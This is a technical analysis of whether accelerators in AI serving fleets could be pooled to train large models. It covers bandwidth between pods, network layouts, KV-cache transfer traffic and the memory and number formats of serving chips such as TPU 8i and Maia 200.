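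The table extends that example to pods of other sizes. It is an original calculation for the same mixture-of-experts model, which has 20 times as many total parameters as active ones. It assumes a batch of 60 million tokens, 10^15 operations per second per accelerator and 400 Gb/s ports for all the GPUs. The last column gives the pool size at which the gradient exchange between pods would start to delay training.

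| Pod | Accelerators | Bandwidth out, per accelerator | Bandwidth out, whole pod | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack, no oversubscription | 72 | 400 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s | 10,800 |
| Meta pod, 2024, 7:1 | 3,000 | 57 Gb/s | 21 TB/s | 64,000 |
| Alibaba HPN pod, 15:1 | 15,000 | 27 Gb/s | 50 TB/s | 150,000 |
| Meta building, 4.5:1 | 18,000 | 89 Gb/s | 200 TB/s | 600,000 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 350 Gb/s | 420 TB/s | 1.3 million |

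The total bandwidth leaving the pod determines the limit, so an oversubscription ratio means little without the pod's size. A Meta pod with 7:1 oversubscription has about six times the outward bandwidth of a rack at full speed.

These limits cover only the gradient exchange between pods. The condition for each copy still applies inside a pod, and expert parallelism must stay where bandwidth is high. The limits also depend on chip speed. A TPU 8t peaks at 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second in its 4-bit format. At half that speed, Google's limit would fall from 1.3 million to about 200,000 chips, not far above the 134,000 that Virgo connects.

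### Networks with fewer paths

Builders can also save money by leaving out whole sets of links. Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, estimated that a full-bandwidth network for 30,000 GPUs at 400 Gb/s cost $200 million and needed about 4.6 megawatts at peak. They proposed the rail-only layout described earlier, which has no spine switches between rails and uses NVLink to move data between them. They calculated that this layout would cut network cost by 38–77%, depending on cluster size and switch radix.

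Wang and colleagues' performance results come from an analytical model, which they checked against published runs on A100 GPUs. Its estimates of hardware utilization were off by 1.8% for a model with a trillion parameters and by 10.8% for one with 22 billion. For dense models, the rail-only network was as fast as the full one. For mixture-of-experts models, the extra forwarding slowed all-to-all exchanges by 8.2% on A100 servers and 11.2% on H100 servers. They considered the effect on training negligible because all-to-all made up only 27% of the traffic in their example, a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with 128 experts added. The share may be larger in current models.

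DeepSeek tested a similar layout on real hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster in which each of a server's eight GPUs connects to its own plane, with no switches between the planes. Traffic between planes passes through another GPU's network card in the same server. DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 GPUs this way, but the design can reach 16,384 with two layers of 64-port switches, at an estimated network cost of $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer fat-tree.

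The researchers changed the cluster's wiring and trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs with both layouts.

| Measurement | Separate planes | Connected rails |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 19.926 s | 19.946 s |
| Tokens per day | 272.80 billion | 272.52 billion |
| MFU | 43.73% | 43.68% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to normal fluctuation and measurement error. This is good evidence that a large mixture-of-experts model can train without direct links between rails, at least when NVLink can forward the traffic. It doesn't show that training works at low bandwidth, because each GPU had a 400 Gb/s port in both layouts. A serving fleet with no links between rails could still suit training if each rail had enough bandwidth between pods.

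### What happens when bandwidth drops

The cleanest test of how much a large run depends on bandwidth between pods would be to repeat the run with that bandwidth cut by known amounts. The closest available measurements come from link failures, which remove bandwidth from a job that is otherwise unchanged.

In a test cluster, Khashab and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 64 servers with four GPUs each. They disabled a link between one server and its leaf switch, which removed one of that connection's four planes and a quarter of its bandwidth. Training steps, which normally took 2.95 seconds, became less than 5% longer. Interrupting a link higher in the network had a negligible effect because traffic could use many other paths.

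The effect was greater in OpenAI's production job with 50,000 GPUs. A faulty optical part repeatedly interrupted four links, three of them to servers in the job. Throughput of the entire job fell by about 25% for the minute that this lasted, then recovered. Araujo and colleagues explain that the slowest node limits the speed of the whole job. Lower bandwidth was only part of the cause, because each time a link drops, it also loses packets and the network cards need time to redirect traffic. When a port stays down, Araujo and colleagues say, the percentage loss in job speed can be significantly smaller than the network card's percentage loss in bandwidth, depending on how the job is laid out.

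Losing a switch in the upper layer did much less harm. During the 75,000-GPU job, one such switch stopped forwarding data, and around a quarter of the connections lost packets. Throughput dipped briefly and then returned almost to normal while the switch was still down. Other switches had enough spare paths to carry its traffic.

Poor load balancing can waste bandwidth even when all the links work. NVIDIA compared its system with standard Ethernet on 64 servers, in a test that forced all traffic through the spine. With standard Ethernet, the median pair of GPUs reached 300 of 400 Gb/s, and some pairs reached only 25. With NVIDIA's system, 99% of pairs reached at least 377. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-V3, a training step took 735 milliseconds on standard Ethernet and 667 on NVIDIA's system. When other machines filled the network with traffic, a step took 1,180 milliseconds on standard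 Ethernet and 668 on NVIDIA's system. NVIDIA sells the better-performing system and chose the comparison, but the results suggest that nominal port speed can overstate w, the bandwidth that a pool can sustain.

The best evidence here on steady reductions in bandwidth comes from simulation. Wang and colleagues simulated training a GPT-style model with a trillion parameters and varied the network speed between NVLink domains. Raising it from 100 to 400 Gb/s per GPU shortened the step by 35.9% when domains had 8 GPUs, but by only 8.0% when they had 256. Cutting it from 400 to 100 Gb/s would therefore lengthen the step by about 56% and 9%, respectively. On 32,768 GPUs in domains of 8, increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 sequences also raised the training speed from 65% to 85% of what it would be if NVLink connected all the GPUs.

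In the model, as in the gradient calculation, larger domains and larger batches make a slow network easier to tolerate. But the lowest speed in this comparison, 100 Gb/s, is four times the low-bandwidth case in the previous section, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with very slow links.

### Clos and torus compared

In the base case of McClure and colleagues' comparison, each accelerator contributes a 100 MB message, links run at 400 Gb/s with one microsecond of latency, and only one collective runs at a time. The Clos network has three layers of switches and one link from each accelerator. In the three-dimensional torus, each accelerator has six links, two in each dimension.

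Below, t is the time to send one message over one link, which is 2 milliseconds. The formulas omit latency and the time to add numbers, both of which are small here. The times for groups of n accelerators are calculated from the paper's full formulas, which include both. The Clos time is listed first and the torus time second.

| Collective | Clos | 3D torus | n = 64 | n = 512 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
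| All-reduce | t log₂ n | 1.5 t n^(1/3) | 13 / 13 ms | 19 / 25 ms | 25 / 49 ms |
| All-gather | t(n − 1) | t(n − 1)/6 | 0.13 / 0.02 s | 1.0 / 0.17 s | 8.2 / 1.4 s |
| All-to-all | t(n − 1) | t(n − 1)n^(1/3)/8 | 0.13 / 0.06 s | 1.0 / 1.0 s | 8.2 / 16 s |

The torus is six times faster at all-gather because each accelerator has six links to receive data on. If both networks gave each accelerator the same total bandwidth, the transfer times would be equal.

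In an all-to-all on a torus, most data passes through other chips on the way, and each hop uses capacity that other messages need. Paths get longer as the torus grows, so the advantage it has at smaller sizes disappears at 512 accelerators. In practice, fewer than 100 accelerators usually take part in any one collective, according to the paper.

The all-reduce times are a poor guide to large gradient exchanges. The Clos formula is based on a method in which accelerators exchange complete running sums in rounds, and each round doubles the number of contributions in each sum. With 4,096 accelerators, each one sends the full 100 MB twelve times, which takes roughly 25 milliseconds. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather sends only about twice the message size and takes roughly 4 milliseconds. McClure and colleagues acknowledge that this can be faster for large messages, but they don't use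 it in their comparison.

### A pool of whatever machines are free

McClure and colleagues found no significant difference between machine placements on a Clos network without oversubscription. Moving members of a group to distant parts of the network adds at most four microseconds of latency and leaves the transfer time unchanged. Araujo and colleagues want full bisection bandwidth because it makes placement simpler. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test, step time was stable on the company's own network with the job's servers scattered at random.

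On a torus, transfer time depends heavily on where the chips in each group sit. Engineers usually assign each kind of parallelism to one dimension, so that each group forms a ring of neighbors. If a group's chips sit at random positions in a three-dimensional torus instead, the average distance between them triples, and so does the transfer time of an all-to-all. Packing the groups that need all-to-all into compact blocks can be faster than the usual arrangement, but it puts the members of other groups farther apart. For 4,096 chips in a two-dimensional torus, the paper's formulas imply that this packing would cut the combined transfer time of an all-to-all and an all-gather by almost three quarters. A company can do this only if it can choose which chips to use.

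Free chips scattered across a torus are therefore less useful for training than the same number in a compact block. Google can ease the problem with optical circuit switches, which redirect light between fibers and can turn part of a larger torus into a complete smaller one. Virgo connects its training pods in a Clos layout, so which pods are used should matter much less than which chips are used within each pod.

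An oversubscribed Clos falls in between, and McClure and colleagues' result for placement doesn't cover it. A job that fits inside one of Meta's 2024 pods avoids the 7:1 oversubscription between pods. If a scheduler spreads the same job evenly over all eight pods, seven eighths of the pairs of its GPUs are in different pods. Expert or tensor parallelism between such pairs could be very slow, so the scheduler would need to keep each model copy, or at least each pipeline stage, inside one pod.

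Spreading a job across more pods can also help, because the GPUs in a pod share its uplinks. If only one in seven joins the run and the others send little data outside the pod, the GPUs in the run can use their full port speed between pods. A company that trained on part of its serving fleet while the rest kept answering users might have this advantage, but it would lose it if it paused the service and added every machine to the run.

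A small pod can also delay a pool that includes much larger ones. Suppose a run on the example model includes a Meta-style pod of 3,000 GPUs and a separate rack of 72 at 400 Gb/s. If each sums its gradients internally, both have to send the same amount of data to the rest of the pool, which takes the pod about 0.14 seconds and the rack about 0.82. In a pool of more than 10,800 accelerators, the rack would still be sending when the backward pass ended, and every other machine would wait for it. The company could combine several racks into one larger model copy so that each sends less data, or leave the rack out and train faster with fewer chips.

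## How are serving machines wired together?

A company that pooled its serving machines would have to start with their existing wiring. Operators have published detailed accounts of their training fabrics, but very little about the networks behind their chatbots and coding agents. Published designs give fairly good support to the usual assumption that serving fleets consist of small pods. It is less certain that bandwidth between the pods is low, as is also usually assumed, and for some fleets this is probably wrong.

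### Why an operator might build small pods

Copies of a served model don't exchange data with each other, so an operator needs a fast network only within each copy. A full-bandwidth network between thousands of copies would cost money and carry little traffic.

Oversubscribing the network saves only a modest amount, though. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) puts the cost of a network without oversubscription at 1.27 to 1.31 times that of one with 2:1 oversubscription, so an operator who accepts 2:1 would save a little under a quarter of the network's cost. If the network costs about $5,000 per GPU, which is within the range DeepSeek estimated for its own designs, the saving is around $1,100 per GPU. That is a small part of the GPU's own cost, and the operator gives up some freedom to train on those machines later.

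### Inside a TPU 8i pod

Google's TPU 8i pod is the clearest published example of a pod designed for serving. It has up to 1,152 chips, compared with 9,600 in a TPU 8t training pod. Its internal links provide 19.2 Tb/s per chip, according to Vahdat, the same as for the training chip. The serving pod has a different layout, called Boardfly, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as having three levels.

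1. **Tray.** Four chips sit on a tray, which has 16 links to the outside.
2. **Group.** Eight trays form a group of 32 chips. Each tray uses 11 of its links for copper cables within the group, so every tray connects directly to the other seven.
3. **Pod.** Up to 36 groups form a pod, in which at most 1,024 chips are active. Optical circuit switches join the groups. The link counts imply that each tray has five links left, or 40 per group, which is enough for a direct connection to each of the other 35 groups.

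The longest path has seven hops, apparently because the direct link between two groups can start on a different tray from the sending chip and end on a different tray from the receiving chip. A message may then need three hops to reach the link (across its own tray, to the other tray and across that tray), one to cross to the other group and three more to reach its destination. This count assumes that any two chips on a tray connect directly, as Google's diagram caption indicates, although the text beside it calls the tray a ring.

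The 16 hops of a torus with the same number of chips matter little in training, because most traffic runs between neighbors. In serving, a mixture-of-experts model needs an all-to-all exchange in layer after layer for every token generated, and each exchange carries little data. With small batches, the delay of these exchanges can account for most of the time per token, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. Google claims that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for this kind of work.

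### What joins the pods to each other

For pooling, the links between TPU 8i pods matter more than the links inside them, but Google's announcements don't give the bandwidth between pods. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the Virgo fabric only as a network for TPU 8t. Siman-Tov and Singh present Virgo as suitable for both training and serving, but give figures only for TPU 8t. StorageReview reports that Virgo joins both chip families in one fabric. This may be correct, but it is a trade publication's interpretation of Google's posts.

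TPU 8i pods are well connected if they connect to Virgo at the same speed as the training chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth per TPU 8t. At that rate, 1,024 chips could send 51 TB/s out of their pod, about as much as one of Alibaba's 15,000-GPU training pods can.

The alternative is Jupiter, Google's general data-center network. StorageReview puts its capacity between two halves of a building at 13 Pb/s, a little over a quarter of Virgo's. If 100,000 TPU 8i chips shared that capacity, each would have at most 260 Gb/s for traffic to the other half, or 130 Gb/s if the figure counts both directions. Storage and user traffic would use some of that bandwidth, and the chips' own connections to Jupiter might be slower. Even so, the lack of a dedicated training fabric wouldn't necessarily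 mean low bandwidth between pods.

Google's older chips fit the usual assumption even less well. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed TPU 8i as "coming soon". The newest generally available chip was Ironwood, which Google sells for both training and inference, in pods of 9,216 chips. TPU generations before 8t used the general data-center network between pods, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Since Virgo provides up to four times the previous bandwidth per chip, an Ironwood chip should have roughly 100 Gb/s, or 115 TB/s for a full pod. A serving fleet of full Ironwood pods would therefore have substantial links between large groups of chips. The number of Google serving sites with full pods is unknown.

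### Reference designs and cloud servers

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack comes with the same scale-out ports whether the buyer plans to train or serve models. The port count sets only an upper limit on bandwidth, since an operator could leave ports unconnected. But a serving fleet doesn't have to have a slow network because of its hardware.

*Network Topology Analysis* (Martin, 2025), a report that the analyst firm Signal65 published with an industry partner, recommends a simpler, rail-only network for infrastructure used mainly for inference. This layout has no spine switches, but every GPU still has a 400 Gb/s port.

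The design can connect at most 1,024 GPUs, or 128 servers, because each of its eight switches has 128 ports at 400 Gb/s and each GPU needs one port. Martin gives the maximum as 8,192 GPUs on the same eight switches, but this appears to be a counting error. A large fleet built this way would consist of pods about the size of a TPU 8i pod, with fast links within each pod and only the front-end network between pods.

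Other servers have slower network cards. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes a serving cluster of 64 NVIDIA H20 GPUs with 800 Gb/s per server, or 100 Gb/s per GPU at eight GPUs per server. Amazon's cloud has related chips for training (Trainium) and inference (Inferentia2) that can be compared directly, though both date from 2022–2023.

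| Server | Accelerators | Scale-out or cloud network | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Inferentia2 (inference) | 12 | 100 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| Amazon, first Trainium (training) | 16 | 800 Gb/s | 50 Gb/s |
| Moonshot AI's H20 cluster (inference) | 8 | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Martin's rail-only design (inference) | 8 | 3,200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| Amazon, H100 (both) | 8 | 3,200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |

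Chips made only for inference can have very little network bandwidth. But a company can also serve models on general-purpose GPU servers, which usually have the same network cards as training servers. The age and type of a fleet's chips may therefore be a better guide to its bandwidth than whether it serves users.

### Models that need many servers

A single copy of a large mixture-of-experts model can occupy many servers, which then need a fast network between them. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 how it served its V3 and R1 models on H800 GPUs. Each prefill unit, which read the prompt, had four servers with 32 GPUs in total. Each decode unit, which wrote the answer, had 18 servers with 144 GPUs. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer across all the GPUs in a unit.

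The traffic inside such a unit is heavy. In V3, each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers as a vector of 7,168 numbers, and each expert returns a vector of the same length. At one byte per number sent and two per number returned, this comes to about 10 MB per token. DeepSeek reported an average output of about 14,800 tokens per second for each decode server, so each GPU would have to send roughly 18 GB/s, or almost 150 Gb/s. The true figure is slightly lower because some experts are in the same server, but it is still more than a third of what a 400 Gb/s port can carry and far more than an Inferentia2 server could provide.

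DeepSeek shows that serving can require a training-quality network among at least 144 GPUs. The experts exchange data only within a unit, so this requirement does not extend to the links between units. But DeepSeek uses serving machines for research and training at night, which suggests that the units share a larger fabric.

Newer hardware makes it easier to serve large models without such a fabric. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of ways to serve models on NVIDIA hardware. For DeepSeek-R1, spreading the experts within one NVLink domain was consistently the best choice, and larger domains improved performance. Models have grown since DeepSeek built its 18-server units, but scale-up domains have grown too. With 72 GPUs in a rack, or 1,024 active chips in a TPU 8i pod, an operator can keep all of a large model's expert traffic on scale-up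 links.

### Moving the key-value cache

Running prefill and decode on separate machines creates another kind of traffic. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while decode produces one token at a time and depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Operators can serve more users by giving each job its own accelerators and settings. The prefill machines must then send the decode machines the key-value (KV) cache, the vectors that attention stores for every token and layer so that the model needn't recompute them for each new token.

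With standard attention, the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 KV heads of size 128. Storing both keys and values at two bytes per number takes about 328 KB per token, so a 4,096-token prompt produces a 1.3 GB cache. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (Ganjihal, 2026) calculates that 100 such requests per second produce 130 GB/s of cache data.

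That is more than 1,000 Gb/s, but many GPUs share the load. Llama 3 70B needs about 5.7 × 10^14 operations to read a prompt of this length. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 100 prompts per second keep about 140 GPUs busy, and each sends about 7 Gb/s. At higher request rates, the operator needs proportionally more GPUs to read the prompts, so the traffic per GPU stays the same.

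Measurements in *Prefill-as-a-Service* agree with this estimate. A server with eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model with standard attention, produced 60 Gb/s of cache, or 7.5 Gb/s per GPU, when reading prompts of 32,000 tokens.

Mitra and colleagues derive the bandwidth that prefill and decode GPUs each need to transfer the cache. For the transfer to overlap fully with the computation, a prefill GPU has to send its part of the cache in the time it takes to read the prompt. A decode GPU has much longer to receive it, because it needs a new cache only when an earlier answer ends and frees a place. Longer prompts reduce the bandwidth needed for sending, since the computation grows faster than the cache. For DeepSeek-R1, they conclude that existing data-center bandwidth is enough.

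This is a calculation by NVIDIA researchers for NVIDIA systems, and "enough" means the networks operators normally install with them. The result removes one reason to expect serving fleets to have exceptional networks, but it doesn't show that their networks are slow.

Caches are also getting smaller. The sizes in this table are Ganjihal's calculations from published model configurations.

| Model | Cache for about 4,000 tokens | Traffic at 100 requests per second |
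|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.3 GB | 130 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | 0.27 GB | 27 GB/s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 GB | 15 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.12 GB | 12 GB/s |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 compress keys and values into one short vector per token and layer. In gpt-oss-120b, half the layers keep only a recent window of the text, and in Qwen3.5-397B, three quarters of the layers keep a fixed-size state. For a given amount of computation, these newer designs put much less data on the network. Ganjihal argues that total traffic won't shrink as much as the caches do, because operators will handle more requests and longer prompts, and that may be true of a whole fleet.

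### Coding agents need more bandwidth

The estimate of 7 Gb/s assumes that the GPUs compute the whole cache before sending it, which is often untrue for coding agents. An agent works in many short turns, each adding a little text, such as a program's output, to a long context. The prefill machines keep the cache from earlier turns and compute only the new part. If the next decode machine doesn't have the earlier part, the prefill machines must send the whole cache after very little computation.

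In a trace of 4,300 coding sessions that Yoon and Yu used, the median turn had a context of 66,700 tokens, of which only 1,100 were new. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for such a context is about 22 GB. On four H100s, the median turn that moves its cache needs 28.6 GB/s per GPU, or about 230 Gb/s, which is more than 30 times what an ordinary prompt needs.

A lower-bandwidth network still works, but users wait longer. In Yoon and Yu's example, prefill takes 176 milliseconds. At full port speed, each GPU sends its quarter of the cache in about 120 milliseconds, so the transfer adds no delay. At half speed, it takes about 243 milliseconds and the user waits 67 milliseconds longer. At 25 Gb/s, by the same calculation, the wait would be almost two seconds per turn. An operator serving many agents has good reason to avoid such slow links between prefill and decode.

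Operators can also reduce this traffic by keeping each session on the same decode machine. In Yoon and Yu's model, only 7.6% of turns then need to move their whole cache. In their simulations, a network with 3:1 oversubscription met its response-time targets almost as often as one at full bandwidth if it spread traffic well over its links. A 3:1 ratio would leave about 133 Gb/s per GPU between racks, five times the low-bandwidth case in the earlier examples.

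Production data on this is scarce. Yoon and Yu analyzed a week of records from one application at Alibaba that separates prefill from decode. In the median hour, the average cache transfer took 1.1 times as long as the average prefill. The network there was evidently too slow to make transfer times negligible, though slow software could also have lengthened them.

The lower bandwidths in other studies are often assumptions rather than measurements of real fleets. *NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) simulated a cluster of 64 GPUs with 100 Gb/s inside a rack, 50 Gb/s between racks in a pod and 25 Gb/s between pods. Elsewhere, the paper gives 10–25 Gb/s between racks and 5–12 Gb/s between pods. Yoon and Yu state that the upper layers of such networks are often oversubscribed, but two of their three references for this describe training networks at Alibaba and Meta.

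In Ojewale's results, a scheduler that took network distance into account sent more caches to nearby machines and cut the average wait for the first token by up to 17.6% compared with a well-tuned scheduler that ignored distance. An operator with good scheduling can therefore manage with less bandwidth between pods.

### Sending caches between data centers

Operators usually keep prefill and decode on one fast fabric, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, because the cache would take too long to transfer over a slower one. A prefill cluster of 512 H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 on 32,000-token prompts would need 3.8 Tb/s of bandwidth to the decode machines. The same cluster running Ring-2.5-1T, whose cache is much smaller, would need only about 170 Gb/s, which an ordinary link between data centers can carry.

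The test used an internal Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters. One cluster had 32 H200s for long prompts, and another had 64 H20s for everything else. The link between them carried about 100 Gb/s, of which cache traffic used 13 Gb/s on average. Together, the clusters handled 54% more requests than a single cluster of 96 H20s, or about 15% more at equal cost. These results come from a throughput model that used measured speeds for each part, so they are more reliable than a pure simulation but were not measured in live service.

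If this practice spreads, operators will have less reason to put serving machines on one fabric. They could also use different chips for prefill and decode, which the researchers say are hard to place in the same facility. Companies usually group accelerators by chip type and location, so a fleet built over several generations may already consist of many separate clusters.

Links sized for this traffic would be far too slow for synchronous training. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that a data center with 10,000 GPUs would need about 1.8 Tb/s to send out all its caches when serving a model like Ring-2.5-1T with very long prompts. If two such sites trained the example model from the earlier sections with the same batch size, exchanging gradients over that link would take about 6.6 seconds. The backward pass would take only 0.44 seconds, assuming each GPU performed 10^15 operations per second.

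### Three kinds of fleet

The evidence fits three kinds of serving fleet, which differ in what connects the pods.

- A **shared-fabric fleet** runs on a network built for training, or on one of similar quality. DeepSeek's fleet is probably of this kind, and so are any TPU 8i pods that Google connects to Virgo at full speed.
- A **thin-link fleet** has its pods in one building or on one campus, but with low bandwidth between them. Separate rail-only clusters joined by a heavily oversubscribed front-end network would be an example.
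- A **scattered fleet** has its pods at many sites, with links sized for user requests, stored data and perhaps some caches. Moonshot AI's two clusters are a small example.

The table applies the gradient condition from the earlier sections to pods of 1,024 accelerators, using the same example model and 10^15 operations per second per accelerator. The bandwidths are illustrative. The scattered fleet's bandwidth is what Moonshot AI's 100 Gb/s link provides when 96 GPUs share it.

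| Fleet | Bandwidth between pods, per accelerator | Largest pool before the exchange delays training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-fabric | 400 Gb/s | 154,000 accelerators |
| Thin-link | 25 Gb/s | 9,600 accelerators |
| Scattered | 1 Gb/s | One pod |

Published information doesn't show what share of the world's serving machines belongs to each kind. Large companies probably have a mixture, since they keep old chips in service and rent capacity from several cloud providers. A chip maker may also be unable to pool some of the machines that use its chips. Google, for example, now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centers (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), and it could not simply add those to its own pool.

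Which kind a fleet is depends on more than distance. Pods in different buildings of Meta's Prometheus cluster could be better connected than pods in the same room elsewhere. A scattered fleet may also include sites with tens of thousands of accelerators on one good fabric. Its owner could train at the largest of these without sending gradients between sites.

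## Could the chips in serving pods train a large model if the network allowed it?

Many companies serve models on the same GPUs that they use for training, so the chips in those fleets can do both. NVIDIA calls its Vera Rubin rack a general-purpose workhorse for both jobs, and DeepSeek uses its serving machines for training at night. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to what serving fleets contain, but this share suggests that serving-only chips are still a minority.

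Specialized serving chips have the basic hardware for training, because they already run forward passes and the backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. To train a model, they also need number formats precise enough for gradients, enough memory to hold several values per weight, and software that can run the backward pass.

### Google's serving chip and its training chip

Google's TPU 8i and TPU 8t allow the most direct comparison because they belong to the same generation. The core counts below come from StorageReview, and the other figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi.

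| | TPU 8i (serving) | TPU 8t (training) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in FP4, a 4-bit format | 10.1 petaFLOP/s | 12.6 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself (SRAM) | 384 MB | 128 MB |
| Main computing cores | 2 | 1 |
| Special units | Collectives Acceleration Engine | SparseCore, LLM Decoder Engine |

The serving chip has 80% of the training chip's peak speed and about a third more memory and memory bandwidth. Serving needs the bandwidth because the chip must read the weights and the stored context again for every token it generates. In training, the chip can use each weight for thousands of tokens after reading it once.

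Gupta and Mugazambi write that both chips "support the full AI lifecycle", and Vahdat says both can run various workloads, although specialization makes them more efficient. Both run MaxText, Google's reference software for training language models, and Google's compiler adapts existing code to the Boardfly layout of TPU 8i pods. This is good evidence that a TPU 8i can train a model, but it doesn't show how fast the training would be.

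The peak speeds don't show that either. An FP4 number can take only 16 values, and xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out that training uses the format less often than inference does. Some parts of training need 8, 16 or 32 bits, and the published figures for those formats are incomplete and hard to reconcile. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaFLOP/s in an 8-bit format for a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, or about 10.1 petaFLOP/s per chip, the same as the FP4 figure. On TPU 8t, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix unit, which implies only about 6.3 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. The serving chip would then be 60% faster than the training chip at 8 bits, which would be strange, so one of the figures may be mislabeled.

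TPU 8t's specialized units probably suit training better than TPU 8i's. Its SparseCores sort tokens by expert and handle the irregular data movement of mixture-of-experts models, according to StorageReview. TPU 8i replaces them with a unit that speeds up small sums across chips, which helps when each step handles few tokens. TPU 8i can still route tokens to experts, since it must do so to serve these models, but training involves far more tokens at once. StorageReview adds that a single large core suits the big matrix multiplications of training, while two cores work better for the small batches of serving.

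By peak speed, 100,000 TPU 8i chips equal 80,000 TPU 8t chips. Even if they achieved only half the utilization of the 8t chips, which is a pessimistic guess, they would equal 40,000, still a very large training cluster. Low-bandwidth links between pods can waste far more computing power than using serving chips would.

### Memory for weights and optimizer state

A serving chip needs to store each weight only once, often in one byte or less. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, also requires two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. How To Scale Your Model counts two bytes for the weight and four for each average, or 10 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model then needs 10 TB, which fills about 35 chips with 288 GB of memory each, before counting activations. Serving it at one byte per weight would take four chips.

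Ten bytes per parameter is a low estimate. Most weight updates are tiny, and a 16-bit format such as BF16 loses any update smaller than about 1/500 of the weight, because the result rounds back to the old value. Mixed-precision training therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, as StorageReview notes, which adds four bytes. Four-byte gradients bring the total to 18 bytes per parameter. At that size, a trillion parameters would fill the memory of 63 chips, or about 6% of the memory in a TPU 8i pod.

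Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs, can take up more space than all of this. Engineers can save only the vector that passes between layers and recalculate the rest as needed, which adds roughly a third more arithmetic. For a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, with about 60 layers and vectors of 14,336 bytes, the saved activations come to 0.86 MB per token. A copy of the model that processes 400,000 tokens per step would have to save about 340 GB.

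If that copy has 740 billion parameters and runs on 72 TPU 8i chips, each chip holds about 103 GB of weights and optimizer state at 10 bytes per parameter. The saved activations add 5 GB and the layer in progress needs some working space, all of which should fit in the chip's 288 GB of memory. An operator would have to regroup chips that currently serve in smaller units, but inside a pod with fast links that is a software change.

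### Chips built only for inference

Microsoft's Maia 200, introduced in January 2026, has 216 GB of memory, so memory capacity would not prevent it from training, but its arithmetic favors serving. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes a matrix unit optimized for 4- to 8-bit formats, and the chip is eight times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. According to *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026), a sponsored analyst report, Microsoft did not design the chip as a general-purpose training platform.

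Its BF16 peak is still 1.27 petaFLOP/s by Shrout's figures, compared with 0.67 for Amazon's Trainium3 and roughly 1 for the H100s that trained Llama 3. The chip also supports 32-bit arithmetic, which the optimizer needs. Training on it would leave most of its speed unused, but the number formats don't make training impossible.

Network links are a harder limit. Maia 200 has no scale-out network, only a scale-up network that joins up to 6,144 chips. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports an all-reduce speed of almost 1.3 TB/s in Microsoft's benchmarks, so gradients could move quickly inside a cluster. Between clusters, gradients would have to use the ordinary data-center network. Dighe and Levin say that leaving out a scale-out network avoids its power use, complexity and cost.

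A single cluster could still train a substantial model. How To Scale Your Model puts the training of Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If 6,144 Maia chips sustained 40% of their BF16 peak, they would finish it in about 23 days. The 40% figure is assumed from ordinary training runs, and reaching it would take considerable software work. Dighe and Levin describe the existing software as an inference platform. It accepts PyTorch code, but performance on this chip depends heavily on tuned routines for each operation, and engineers would have to write and tune those for the backward pass.

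NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU is much less suitable. Each chip relies on 500 MB of very fast on-chip memory, so NVIDIA's rack of 256 chips has 128 GB in total. At 10 bytes per parameter, a rack could hold the training state of a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. A trillion parameters would take 20,000 chips, compared with 35 TPU 8i chips. The trays in a rack can also have up to 12 TB of ordinary memory in total, which is enough capacity for a trillion parameters, but every weight update would then depend on memory far slower than the on-chip memory the LPU was designed to use.

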